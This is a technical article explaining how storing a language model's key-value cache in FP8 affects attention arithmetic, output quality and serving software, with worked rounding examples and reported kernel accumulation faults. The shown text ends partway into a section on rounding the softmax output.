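# Storing the key-value cache in FP8: effects on attention precision, output quality and refusals

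## What the key-value cache is and what the FP8 setting changes

A large language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the server (the software that runs the model) stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. In a long conversation, it can take up as much GPU memory as the model's weights. To save memory, many operators store it in an 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, instead of the usual 16-bit format. NVIDIA describes FP8 caches as well established in production.

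Storing each number in fewer bits means rounding it, which is called quantisation. Rounded keys and values slightly change the model's calculation at every step, and sometimes change the words it produces. Most published tests measure whether benchmark scores drop. Fewer studies test whether a model that refuses a harmful request with a 16-bit cache will answer it with a lower-precision one. Almost all of that evidence comes from small or older open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and it may not apply to the largest current systems.

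### How attention uses the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers: stacks of layers that carry a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer contains attention heads, the parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Inside a head, learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones, a query q, a key k and a value v. For the newest token the head then computes

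softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here K holds the keys of all tokens so far, one per row, V holds their values, and d is the length of a key. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d, which gives each token's attention logit. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. For two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value. Errors in the values enter this sum directly, but errors in the keys first pass through the exponential and change the weights.

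A token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Its key and value therefore don't change as the text grows, so the server can compute them once and store them. The token's query is needed only at its own step, so it isn't stored. Without a cache, the server would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text for every new token.

The server generates an answer in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill, it runs the prompt through the model in one pass, which fills the cache with the prompt's keys and values and produces the first token of the answer. Decoding produces the rest. According to NVIDIA, each decoding step takes a full pass through the model, in which the attention layers fetch the keys and values of all previous tokens, compute one new pair and append it to the cache. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy because each read of the weights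 is used for thousands of tokens. When the server decodes a single answer, those units are mostly idle until data arrives from memory, and the cache makes up a larger share of that data as the context grows.

### Memory and speed

The size of the cache follows from the shape of the model. AWS Neuron's *KV Cache Quantization*, a guide to Amazon's software for its own AI chips, has the formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

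Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. In BF16, a 16-bit format, its cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the number of bytes per stored number. At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 16 GiB, roughly the size of the model's eight billion weights in BF16. FP8 halves the cache to 64 KiB per token and 8 GiB at full context.

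Llama-3.1-8B already reduces the size of its cache through grouped-query attention, in which its 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache System*, the cache allocates space only for the shared heads. If each query head had its own key-value head, the same context would need 64 GiB. Cache size also depends more on the model's shape than on its number of weights. GPT-OSS 120B is far larger than Llama-3.1-8B but has a smaller cache, which AWS Neuron calculates at 9.66 GB for a 131,000-token sequence, or 4.83 GB in FP8. Each simultaneous user needs a separate cache, so an operator can use the memory FP8 saves for longer contexts or more users per GPU.

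FP8 also speeds up decoding when the context is long. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reports results for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. With FP8, the decoding time each cached token adds fell from about 44 to 24 nanoseconds, or 54% of its BF16 level. FP8 also added a fixed overhead of 0.14 milliseconds per step, so it decoded faster than BF16 only beyond about 7,000 tokens of context.

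### The number formats

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. The exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa sets the number's position between that power and the next. More exponent bits widen the range of magnitudes a format covers, and more mantissa bits make the values it can represent closer together. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), by engineers at NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defines the two FP8 formats. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits.

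| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Spacing between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1/128 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | about 0.000061 | 1/1,024 |
| E4M3 | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 1/64 (about 0.016) | 1/8 |
| E5M2 | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | about 0.000061 | 1/4 |

In the E4M3 byte 0 1000 101, for example, the sign bit 0 means the number is positive. The exponent field 1000 is binary for 8, and subtracting the format's fixed offset, or bias, of 7 gives an exponent of 1. The mantissa 101 stands for 5/8, so the number is 2¹ × (1 + 5/8) = 3.25. The next E4M3 number up is 3.5, so E4M3 stores a key coordinate of 3.3 as 3.25. BF16 would store it as 3.297, and E5M2, whose steps are twice as wide as those of E4M3, would store it as 3.5.

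The spacing between representable values doubles with each power of two. E4M3 has steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2, and steps of 32 between 256 and 448. *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists exponents from −6 to 8 for E4M3, which makes its smallest normal value 2⁻⁶, or 1/64. Below that, values are spaced evenly, 1/512 apart, down to zero, so relative precision falls quickly. E5M2 has the same exponent field and bias as FP16, so its smallest normal value is also 2⁻¹⁴. An E5M2 number is in effect an FP16 number without its last eight mantissa bits.

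Documentation gives two different maximums for E4M3, and each belongs to a real format. SGLang's guide lists ±240, while NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache*, a guide to the company's runtime for embedded devices, lists 448. A format that follows the IEEE floating-point standard reserves its top exponent code for infinities and error values, which leaves 240 as the largest ordinary number. The 2022 definition has no infinities and uses nearly all of those codes for ordinary numbers, which raises the maximum to 448. PyTorch, the programming library, calls this version E4M3FN. AWS Neuron clips keys and values at 240 on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and at 448 on Trainium3.

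The original FP8 definition recommends E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which are needed only for training. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs, including keys and values. SGLang also recommends E4M3 for the cache, but supports E5M2 for users who need its wider range.

### Scales and calibration

Keys and values can fall outside the E4M3 range, so the server can divide them by a scale before rounding and multiply by the same scale afterwards. If the largest key coordinate in a layer is 896, a scale of 2 reduces it to 448, the largest E4M3 number. With a scale of 1, a server that clips to the format's range also stores 448, but the coordinate comes back at half its original size.

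8-bit integers are evenly spaced, so a badly chosen scale reduces precision across the whole tensor. The spacing between FP8 values grows with their size, so the relative rounding error in the middle of the range barely depends on the scale. A poor scale mainly affects the two ends, clipping the largest values and reducing precision for the smallest. E4M3's largest value is 28,672 times its smallest normal value, so once the scale fits the largest coordinate, every coordinate down to 1/28,672 of that size keeps its three mantissa bits.

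Calibration means choosing the scales from sample data. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* describes a quantisation tool that runs sample text through the model, records the largest magnitude among each layer's keys and the largest among its values, divides each by 448 and saves the results with the model. The tool uses news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset unless the operator supplies other text. The worked example in vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* uses 512 chat conversations, each cut off at 2,048 tokens. These scales stay fixed, so if a later prompt produces a key larger than any in the sample, that key will exceed the range FP8 can represent at that scale.

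Engineers disagree about how much calibration matters for FP8. AWS Neuron warns that leaving scales at 1.0 usually degrades accuracy substantially and recommends it only for debugging. Kübler and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests at 1.0, as a deliberate worst case, and concluded that an uncalibrated FP8 cache is a good enough starting point for many long-context deployments. They advise calibration if a model's accuracy loss persists. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the models and hardware each group considered, since a scale of 1.0 does no harm to a model whose keys and values already fit the format.

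The group of numbers that shares a scale can be large or small. A per-tensor scale covers all the keys, or all the values, in a layer. A per-head scale covers one key-value head. Per-token and per-channel scales are finer still, where a channel is one coordinate of the key or value vector. With smaller groups, an outlier channel, whose values are far larger than the rest, affects fewer other numbers, but the additional scales need more storage and sometimes more time.

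Which scales are easiest to apply depends on what attention sums over. A logit is a sum over the channels of one key. If the whole key shares a scale, as it does with per-tensor, per-head and per-token scales, the server can compute the sum from the stored FP8 numbers and multiply by the scale once at the end. A per-channel key scale varies within the sum, so the server has to multiply it into the query beforehand. For values, the sum runs over tokens. The server can therefore apply a per-channel value scale at the end, but it has to multiply a per-token scale into the attention weights first.

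### Two kinds of FP8 cache, and FP8 weights

An "FP8 KV cache" can mean either of two calculations. AWS Neuron sets them side by side.

With storage-only quantisation, the server rounds keys and values to FP8 as it writes them to the cache and converts them back to 16 bits when it reads them. The query and the attention arithmetic stay in 16 bits. Converting back does not recover the precision lost in rounding, so a coordinate of 3.3 that was stored as 3.25 is read back as 3.25. According to SGLang, decoding can become extremely slow if the server converts the cache in a separate pass instead of inside the attention kernel, the GPU program that computes attention.

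With FP8 attention, the server also rounds the query to FP8, then multiplies the query by the keys and the attention weights by the values on the GPU's FP8 units. The softmax output needs no separate scale because it lies between 0 and 1. The hardware is supposed to add up the products at higher precision, but faults in that step have caused some of the worst failures in FP8 attention kernels. FP8 attention rounds more quantities to 8 bits than storage-only quantisation does, so testing one method does not establish how the other behaves.

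The same FP8 setting can run either method. Kübler and colleagues write that in vLLM, a widely used open-source server, the option `--kv-cache-dtype fp8` turns on FP8 attention on an H100 with the FlashAttention 3 kernel. Amazon's version of vLLM for its own chips accepts the same value but computes attention in BF16. According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*, the option saved memory but did not reduce latency, because vLLM did not yet combine the conversion with the attention calculation. A study that reports only "vLLM with an FP8 cache" may therefore have tested either method, depending on the vLLM version and the GPU.

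The two methods can also differ in when rounding first affects attention. In Amazon's implementation, prefill attention runs in BF16 on freshly computed keys and values, and only decoding reads the rounded copies, so the rounding doesn't affect the first token of an answer. vLLM's FP8 attention also covers prefill. Rounded values can also enter prefill when a server reuses the cache between requests. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM does this by default for prompts that begin with the same text, such as a shared system prompt. The next request's prefill then uses the keys and values already rounded to FP8 for that text.

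Quantising the weights is a separate choice from quantising the cache. Weight quantisation rounds the model's learned parameters once, before anyone sends a prompt, so every request uses the same rounded weights. Cache quantisation rounds the keys and values computed for each conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. NVIDIA's *Quantization* lists the FP8 cache separately from its recipes for weights, and an operator can switch it on for a model whose weights are still in 16 bits. In NVIDIA's hardware table, Ampere GPUs support an FP8 cache but none of the FP8 weight recipes, because they have no FP8 arithmetic units. "FP8" in the name of a downloadable model normally refers to its weights.

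### Defaults in serving software

None of the three main open-source servers uses an FP8 cache by default for every model. In vLLM, `--kv-cache-dtype` defaults to `auto`, which uses the model's data type, usually BF16. One exception is DeepSeek-V3.2, which defaults to FP8 unless the operator selects BF16. The value `fp8` means E4M3 on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. vLLM also offers E5M2, variants with separate scales for each token and head, and several 4-bit and 3-bit formats. `--kv-cache-dtype-skip-layers` keeps chosen layers at the model's own precision.

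If the model's files contain scales, vLLM loads them; otherwise it sets them to 1.0. An older option estimated scales from a single batch of random tokens at start-up. vLLM's developers deprecated it and scheduled its removal for version 0.19, and the current list of cache options no longer includes it. When someone selects an FP8 cache, the configuration code that contains the deprecation notice also logs a message that accuracy may drop without a proper scaling factor.

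SGLang, another open-source server, also defaults to `auto` and offers E4M3, E5M2 and two 4-bit formats. It accepts one scale per tensor, from the model's files or a separate JSON file. If it finds none, it uses 1.0, with a similar warning about accuracy. In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own server, `auto` takes the cache format from the model's configuration, so a downloaded model can run with an FP8 cache that the operator did not choose. Users can also turn on the FP8 cache by hand for models that do not specify one. To use a 4-bit cache, they must first quantise the model offline.

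### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is an answer that declines a request, often with a stock opening such as "I can't help with that". Models learn to refuse during post-training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and the resulting model will continue a harmful request much as it would continue anything else. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to change the weights so that refusals become likely for some requests and stay unlikely for others.

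Some services use a separate filter to block prompts or answers, and the cache format does not affect the filter's rules. The model itself generates a refusal through ordinary decoding, computing probabilities for each next token with the same attention heads it uses for everything else. No component inside the model stores a decision to refuse. After the model generates the first words of a refusal, their keys and values join those of the prompt in the cache, and with an FP8 cache each later token depends on the rounded copies.

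## What the arithmetic predicts for attention

An FP8 cache can affect an answer only through the attention calculation, and the effect of one rounded key on the head's output can be worked out by hand. For a key coordinate between 1 and 2, the rounding error is at most 0.0625 in E4M3, 0.125 in E5M2 and about 0.004 in BF16. The gaps between representable values widen as coordinates get larger, so E4M3 changes any coordinate in its normal range by at most about 6%, and typically by 2 to 3%.

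### From a rounded key to a changed weight

Write δk for the stored key minus the original one. The head computes its logit from k + δk, and multiplying out gives the original logit plus an error:

δ = q·δk / √d

Whang, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-QK* that an error δkⱼ on key channel j adds qⱼδkⱼ/√d to the attention score, so the same rounding error changes the score more where the query is large. Their 2-bit cache keeps the one key channel where they expect the largest query values in BF16.

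After the softmax, token A's weight relative to token B's is e raised to the difference between their logits, so an error δ in A's logit multiplies that ratio by e^δ. If both logits have errors, the factor is e^(δA − δB). A's own weight w becomes

w·e^δ / (1 − w + w·e^δ)

For two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, an error of 0.03 in the larger logit moves its weight from 0.881 to 0.884.

FP8 attention rounds the query as well. Du, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *BitDecoding-FP4*, split the resulting error in q·k into two terms, which they then scale like the logit:

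(q + δq)·δk + δq·k

The left-hand term comes from rounding the key and the right-hand term from rounding the query. When both were rounded to the 4-bit format NVFP4, the query term made up 60% of the squared logit error. In E4M3 the two terms should be about equal, because every coordinate of both vectors is off by a similar percentage. Two independent errors of equal size combine to √2 times one of them, so the typical logit error should be about 40% larger with FP8 attention than with storage-only quantisation. Rounding the attention weights to FP8 can also turn very small weights into zeros.

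### Two worked cases

To estimate a typical error, Tuncer, Becker and Pfeil (2026), in *Quantized Keys Steal Attention*, treat the rounding errors of different channels as independent random numbers, spread evenly over half a step in either direction. The variance of the logit error is then

σ² = (1 / 12d) × Σ qⱼ²Δⱼ²

where Δⱼ is the step size in channel j. They derive this for integer grids. For FP8, Δⱼ is the step at the size of that particular coordinate.

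Suppose a head has d = 128, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and every query and key entry is about 1. E4M3 values are spaced 1/8 apart just above 1 and 1/16 apart just below it. If half the key entries fall on each side of 1, the logit error has standard deviation σ = 0.03, so rounding typically changes the ratio of two attention weights by a few per cent. The error would reach 0.71 if all 128 key entries were off by the maximum 0.0625 in the direction that raises the logit, but independent rounding almost never produces that.

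The error is much larger if one key channel is an outlier with a value of 100 and the query's value in that channel is 5. E4M3 values near 100 are 8 apart, and 100 is exactly halfway between 96 and 104, where standard rounding gives 96. The logit falls by 5 × 4 / √128 = 1.77, which divides the token's weight relative to any other token's by 5.9. In the two-token example, a drop of that size would reduce the larger weight from 0.88 to 0.56. The other 127 channels together still contribute a typical error of only 0.03.

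| Format | Typical logit error, all entries about 1 | Step near 100 | Largest logit error from a channel with key near 100 and query 5 | Resulting factor in the weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| E4M3 | 0.03 | 8 | 1.77 | 5.9 |
| E5M2 | 0.06 | 16 | 3.54 | 34 |

Some real models have outliers of this kind, and others barely have them. In *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression*, Swain, Han and colleagues (2026) cut keys into groups of four coordinates and compared the largest group with the median. The largest was more than 250 times the median in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B, while the ratio peaked at about 10 in Mistral-7B. Published measurements mostly cover small or older open-weight models, so the arithmetic alone is not enough to predict how well FP8 would preserve the keys of the largest current models.

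### Keys compared with values

Errors in the values don't pass through the exponential. They reach the output as a weighted sum, so they partly cancel if they are independent and average to zero. D'Alberto (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant*, says the error falls as 1/√S for a sequence of S tokens. This assumes that attention is spread evenly, in which case the output error over 100 tokens would be a tenth of the error in a single value. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the errors don't average out, and the output has about the same 2 to 3% error as that token's value.

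D'Alberto argues that key errors, by contrast, do not average out over the sequence. That holds for large errors but not for small ones. When δ is small, e^δ is close to 1 + δ, and the change in the output is approximately

Σ wᵢδᵢ(vᵢ − o)

where o is the original output. This is also a weighted sum, and independent errors cancel in it just as value errors do. With δ around 0.03, a key error shifts the output by about 3% of the distance between that token's value and the output, which is close to the effect of rounding the value itself. In a head without outliers, then, E4M3 keys and E4M3 values should do similar amounts of damage. Keys become the weak side when logit errors approach 1, as in the outlier case.

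The effect of a large key error also depends on how far ahead the leading token is. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *KVTuner* that only heads with sparse, concentrated attention are consistently robust to low-precision caches, because a dominant token keeps nearly all the weight whatever happens to the others. D'Alberto describes concentrated attention as the dangerous case, in which a small error in the best-matching key can shift the weight to a different token. Both views are consistent with the formula above, under which the heads at risk are those where several tokens nearly tie. If a token leads its only rival by 7 logits, an error of 1.77 against it reduces its weight from 99.9% to 99.5%. If it leads by 1 logit, the same error reduces its weight from 73% to 32%.

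Keys also needed more precision than values in experiments with integer caches. Li and colleagues gave keys and values different bit-widths and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 9.56 with both at 8 bits, 9.39 with 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 220.83 with 4-bit keys and 8-bit values. 4-bit keys did little harm to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but 2-bit keys raised its perplexity to 31.92, compared with 10.04 when only the values were at 2 bits. *More for Keys, Less for Values* (Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.2% on the GSM8K maths test with 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, and 54.7% with the bit-widths swapped.

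This is partly because keys have much larger norms than values, as Hariri and colleagues found. At 4 bits, the mean squared error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's keys was 0.235 on one test set, about 40 times that of its values. Keys also have persistent large channels, which values lack, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). These experiments all reduce keys, values or both to 2 or 4 bits, where rounding errors are many times larger than in E4M3. They show whether keys or values fail first as precision falls, but an FP8 cache may be precise enough that neither fails.

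### Errors that every token shares

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax weights, because it multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor. If the outlier channel holds 100 in every token, for example, E4M3 stores 96 each time and every logit drops by 1.77, but the weights stay the same. Rounding error therefore affects the weights only to the extent that it differs from token to token.

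Rounding to steps of 8 makes small differences between tokens either disappear or grow. Keys of 97 and 99 both round to 96, but keys of 99 and 101 round to 96 and 104, so a difference of 2 becomes 8. With a query of 5, the gap between the second pair's logits grows from 0.88 to 3.54.

Position encoding is another source of differences. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This makes the product of a query and a key depend on the distance between their tokens. Some pairs rotate faster than others. Values are not rotated. Servers usually cache keys after the rotation, so a channel that was constant before it varies with position in the cache.

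For example, suppose a pair of key coordinates is (100, 0) in every token before rotation. In a token rotated by 0 degrees, the first coordinate stays at 100 and E4M3 stores it as 96, an error of −4. In a token rotated by 30 degrees, it becomes 86.6 and E4M3 stores it as 88, an error of +1.4. If the query is 5 on that coordinate and 0 on its partner, these errors change the gap between the two logits by 2.39 and the ratio of the tokens' attention weights by a factor of 11, even though both tokens had the same values in this pair before rotation.

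Rounding errors affect attention less in slow pairs. With the original RoPE settings and d = 128, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a rotation, so nearby tokens usually store the same rounded value and most of the error cancels. Over a long context, the slow rotation adds up. Whang and colleagues found that it changes the channel statistics their 2-bit method relies on, and they counter it by storing each key relative to an anchor at the start of its 2,048-token block.

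The error from rounding queries to FP8 also partly cancels in the softmax. The error in each logit is δq·k, and the part of k shared by all cached keys shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### Key biases in Qwen models

Keys in Qwen's older models have a large shared component. In most models, a key is a learned matrix times the token's vector. These Qwen models then add a fixed vector, called a bias, to every key before RoPE. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports key biases as large as 402 in Qwen-1.5B, and extreme outlier channels from the same cause in the 7B model. Reasoning models that DeepSeek built from these two inherited the biases.

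Near 402, the available E4M3 values are 384, 416 and 448. Coordinates of 401 and 407 both round to 416, so the difference of 6 between them is lost. Rounding can also enlarge a difference. The halfway point between 384 and 416 is 400, so 399 becomes 384 while 401 becomes 416. With a query value of only 1 on this channel, the true difference of 2 would change the ratio of the two attention weights by a factor of 1.19, but the stored difference of 32 changes it by a factor of 17. BF16 is also coarse in this range, but its values are 2 apart, compared with 32 for E4M3.

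RoPE then rotates the bias into its partner channel and back as the position changes. Liu and colleagues found that this makes the magnitudes of the values in the key channels vary strongly along the sequence. The variation also affected calibration. They quantized the weights, activations and cache of DeepSeek's 1.5B model to 4 bits, using a method that learns to smooth out outliers. The quantized model averaged 32.5% over five benchmarks after calibration on 2,000-token texts and 43.0% after calibration on 8,000-token texts, compared with 48.7% in BF16.

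Subtracting the shared part before rounding reduces the error, because the remainder is small and FP8 has finer steps for small values. A remainder of 3, for instance, lies in a range with steps of 0.25. A better scale does not solve the problem, even one for that channel alone, because FP8's relative rounding error barely depends on the scale.

Liu and colleagues did this by quantising keys before adding the bias. With a 4-bit integer cache and one scale per channel, DeepSeek's 7B model averaged 7.5% on their benchmarks when they quantised the keys with the bias included and 61.6% when they left it out, compared with 63.3% in BF16. However, the server then has to add the bias and apply RoPE each time it reads a key.

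Another way is to subtract a fixed average μ from the rotated keys, as Zhang (2026) does in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*. This lowers every logit for a query q by the same amount, q·μ/√d, so the attention weights would not change in exact arithmetic. Averaging over positions preserves the bias in slow pairs, but the average tends towards zero in fast pairs, so subtracting it removes little there.

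Zhang reports that several models in the Qwen2 family collapse when vLLM stores their cache in FP8. In the first layer, the key bias after RoPE accounts for at least 99.7% of the average key's energy (its summed squares). Keeping only that layer in BF16 repaired the models, although one recovered only partly. *Easy-Kuant* (2026), an anonymous paper that Zhang cites, traces the same collapse to a few channels that stay large at every token after rotation. These are the channels where slowly rotating pairs would leave a bias. However, Zhang could not use first-layer statistics, computed from the weights alone, to predict which of these models would fail. The damage depends on the queries and on how later layers respond, as well as on the size of the bias.

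### Integer grids and the ends of the FP8 range

With integer quantization, one outlier makes rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale. If the largest coordinate in a key is 100, 8-bit integers with a single scale have steps of 100/127, or about 0.79, in every channel. With 4-bit integers the steps are about 14, so coordinates of size 1 all round to 0. Swain and colleagues measured a perplexity above 17,000 for Qwen2.5-7B with plain 4-bit integers, compared with 7.59 at 16 bits.

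When a key has an outlier, FP8 produces a large error only in the outlier channel, so whether FP8 or 8-bit integers are more accurate depends on the query. If the query is 5 on the outlier channel and 1 elsewhere, the typical logit error is about 1.0 in E4M3 and 0.25 with 8-bit integers. If the query is 0.5 on the outlier channel instead, the errors are 0.1 and 0.23, so E4M3 is more accurate.

So the Qwen models' caches may be easier to store in 8-bit integers than in FP8. Liu and colleagues put weights, activations and cache into 8-bit integers and, with the best method for each model, lost less than one point on average, even on the DeepSeek models with the large key biases. They did not test an FP8 cache, and Zhang's failures came from different serving software, so their result only indirectly supports what the step sizes predict. Integer formats can also store an offset with the scale,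 so an integer cache with one scale and offset per channel can subtract a constant bias, which an FP8 cache with only a scale cannot do. In Zhang's single runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KIVI, an integer format with per-channel keys, avoided the collapse. SmoothAttention, a key-smoothing method, avoided it only when the first layer also stayed in BF16.

The scale matters at the two ends of the FP8 range. Suppose two tokens' keys have values of 460 and 560 in a channel where the query is 1. With a scale of 1.0, clipping turns both into 448, the E4M3 maximum, and erases a gap of 8.8 logits, a factor of about 7,000 in their relative weight. A calibrated scale of 1.25 would prevent this. RoPE can cause clipping even when the unrotated key fits the format. If a pair has 402 in one coordinate and more than 198 in the other, its length exceeds 448, so at some positions the rotation pushes a coordinate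 past the limit. E5M2 has ample range for such values, but its steps near 402 are 64 wide.

E4M3 rounds any magnitude below 1/1,024, half its smallest step, to zero. Rounding at this scale barely affects keys. If all 128 coordinates of a key were off by 1/1,024 in the worst direction, and every query coordinate had magnitude 1, the logit would move by only 0.011. Values are affected more, because a layer whose values are all tiny also has a tiny output, so the error can be a large share of it. For example, a value coordinate of 0.003 rounds to 0.0039, a 30% error. Since keys tend to be much larger than values, an uncalibrated scale of 1.0 mainly risks clipping keys and losing precision in values.

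### Why random key errors raise weights

Random logit errors that average to zero still bias the attention weights. Suppose half of a group of keys have a logit error of +1 and half have −1. Their exponentials are multiplied by 2.72 and 0.37 respectively, which average to 1.54. More generally, Tuncer et al. and D'Alberto both derive that zero-mean noise with variance σ² multiplies the average exponential by about e^(σ²/2).

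For the ordinary entries in the earlier example, σ is 0.03 and this factor is less than 1.0005. With the outlier, errors spread evenly between −1.77 and +1.77 raise the average exponential by 61%.

D'Alberto notes that the bias cancels if every key has the same noise variance, because the softmax divides it out. It remains when some keys are rounded and others are exact, or when some keys are noisier than others. The second case applies to an FP8 cache because a key twice as large has errors about twice as large. Rounding therefore inflates the larger key's exponential more. If large keys also tend to have high logits, the head will on average give them slightly too much attention.

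Tuncer and colleagues studied attention over a mix of rounded and exact keys in video models, which generate a chunk of frames while reading earlier chunks from a cache. With a 2-bit integer cache, attention shifted towards the old frames. They corrected this by subtracting σ²/2 from each cached logit. On the MAGI-1 model, the correction raised a video quality score from 70.2 to 78.0, compared with 78.3 for the BF16 cache. In a small test on three language models that processed long prompts in chunks, a 2-bit cache generally worsened predictions, and the correction recovered some of the loss.

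They expect less benefit in ordinary decoding, where at most one key, the newest token's, is exact and the rest are quantized. Attention again mixes larger groups of exact and quantized keys when a server keeps selected tokens in 16 bits, as Zhang does with the first four and Whang and colleagues do with the first 64 and the latest 256. At FP8 precision the bias should still be negligible in most heads, because it depends on the square of an already small error.

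### Errors that stay in the cache

The server rounds each key and value once and reads the same rounded copy at every later step, so their errors stay fixed. The effect of a key's error on attention still varies, because each new query multiplies δk, so a token that receives too much weight at one step may receive too little at the next. If successive queries are similar in an outlier channel, the error can keep shifting the token's weight in the same direction.

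Attention weights always add up to 1, so the output contains a weighted average of the rounding errors in the values, however many tokens the cache holds. Reading more rounded tokens therefore does not by itself make the error larger, and the average error tends to shrink when attention spreads over more tokens.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe errors as accumulating both through the layers and along the text. Each layer computes its keys and values from the slightly altered output of the layers below it, and the server rounds those keys and values too. In their formula, the error at one layer and token depends on all the earlier ones, but the formula gives no rate of growth. Hariri and colleagues argue that layers can amplify errors, using an upper bound for a simplified layer without normalisation, the rescaling step that real transformers apply in every layer. Neither argument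 shows that a small FP8 error must grow.

If rounding changes a token, though, every later token depends on different text. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model solving a maths problem with a 2-bit cache wrote 20 + 4 + 4 = 28 where the 16-bit version had 20 − 4 − 4 = 12, and it reached a wrong final answer. With 8-bit integers, they measured relative errors in the attention output below 3%, which they consider usually too small to change a token. But a long answer gives small errors many chances to change one, particularly where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. If rounding had a constant 0.1% chance of changing the token at each step, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens would be 63%.

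## Measurements and bug reports from FP8 attention kernels

An attention kernel can add errors beyond those in the stored keys and values. With FP8 attention, it also rounds the query and the softmax output to FP8, and in a long context it sums more than 100,000 products for each output coordinate. In one well-documented case, summation errors did far more damage than all the rounding to FP8.

### The accumulation fault on Hopper GPUs

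Kübler and colleagues tested vLLM on Hopper GPUs, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100. In their needle-in-a-haystack test, a model had to find one fact in a text of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was 91% in BF16 and 13% with FP8 attention in the FlashAttention 3 kernel.

They traced the loss to the tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply matrices. When attention multiplies the softmax weights by the values, each output coordinate is a sum over every token in the cache. Hopper is documented as keeping the running sum of FP8 products in 32-bit registers, but in practice the intermediate sums are less precise. The errors become severe when a sum has 100,000 terms or more. The product of a query and a key is much less affected because it sums only over the channels of one head, usually 64 to 256.

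Rounding can make a long sum lose its small terms. Suppose a register keeps four significant digits and holds 1,000. Adding 0.4 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000. Ten thousand such additions should bring the total to 5,000, but it stays at 1,000. In a long context, most terms are similarly small compared with the running total.

Kübler and colleagues fixed the kernel with two-level accumulation. The tensor cores add up a short run of products, and the kernel then adds this partial sum to a true 32-bit register. In the decimal example, a thousand additions of 0.4 starting from zero give exactly 400, and ten of these partial sums bring the total to the correct 5,000. Accuracy on the retrieval test rose to 89%. The cache, the query and the softmax output were all still in FP8, so rounding them lowered accuracy on this test by only about 2 points, compared with 76 for the accumulation fault.

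Two-level accumulation needs more registers, which slows prefill. Tuning recovered much of the speed for heads with 64 or 128 channels. On gemma-4-E2B, whose heads have 256, the part of prefill time that grows with the square of the prompt length was still about 1.6 times its BF16 level. Operators can switch two-level accumulation off, but Kübler and colleagues recommend extensive accuracy tests first. A proposed patch uses the 32-bit register only every few steps and recovers the prefill speed.

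The speed comparisons use vLLM 0.10.2 as the version before the changes and 0.19.1 as the version after. Poor long-context results from the older version on a Hopper GPU may therefore come from the accumulation fault rather than from rounding the cache to FP8.

Kübler and colleagues report that the problem no longer occurs on the B200, from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, so the kernel does not need two-level accumulation there. They do not say what NVIDIA changed. Their B200 tests also used a different kernel, FlashInfer, so the results do not isolate the effect of the hardware. They tested accuracy on the B200 with two Qwen3-30B models, but ran the newer Qwen3.5-27B only on Hopper.

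Zhang ran into a similar problem while writing a kernel for 4-bit integers on Hopper. The kernel read each stored integer c as 1,024 + c and removed the contribution of the 1,024s after computing the sum. Over thousands of tokens, the relative error grew to 2%. Subtracting 1,024 before the multiplication reduced the error to about 0.02%.

### Rounding the softmax output

Lau (2026), in *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention*, examined when the conversion of the softmax output to E4M3 fails.

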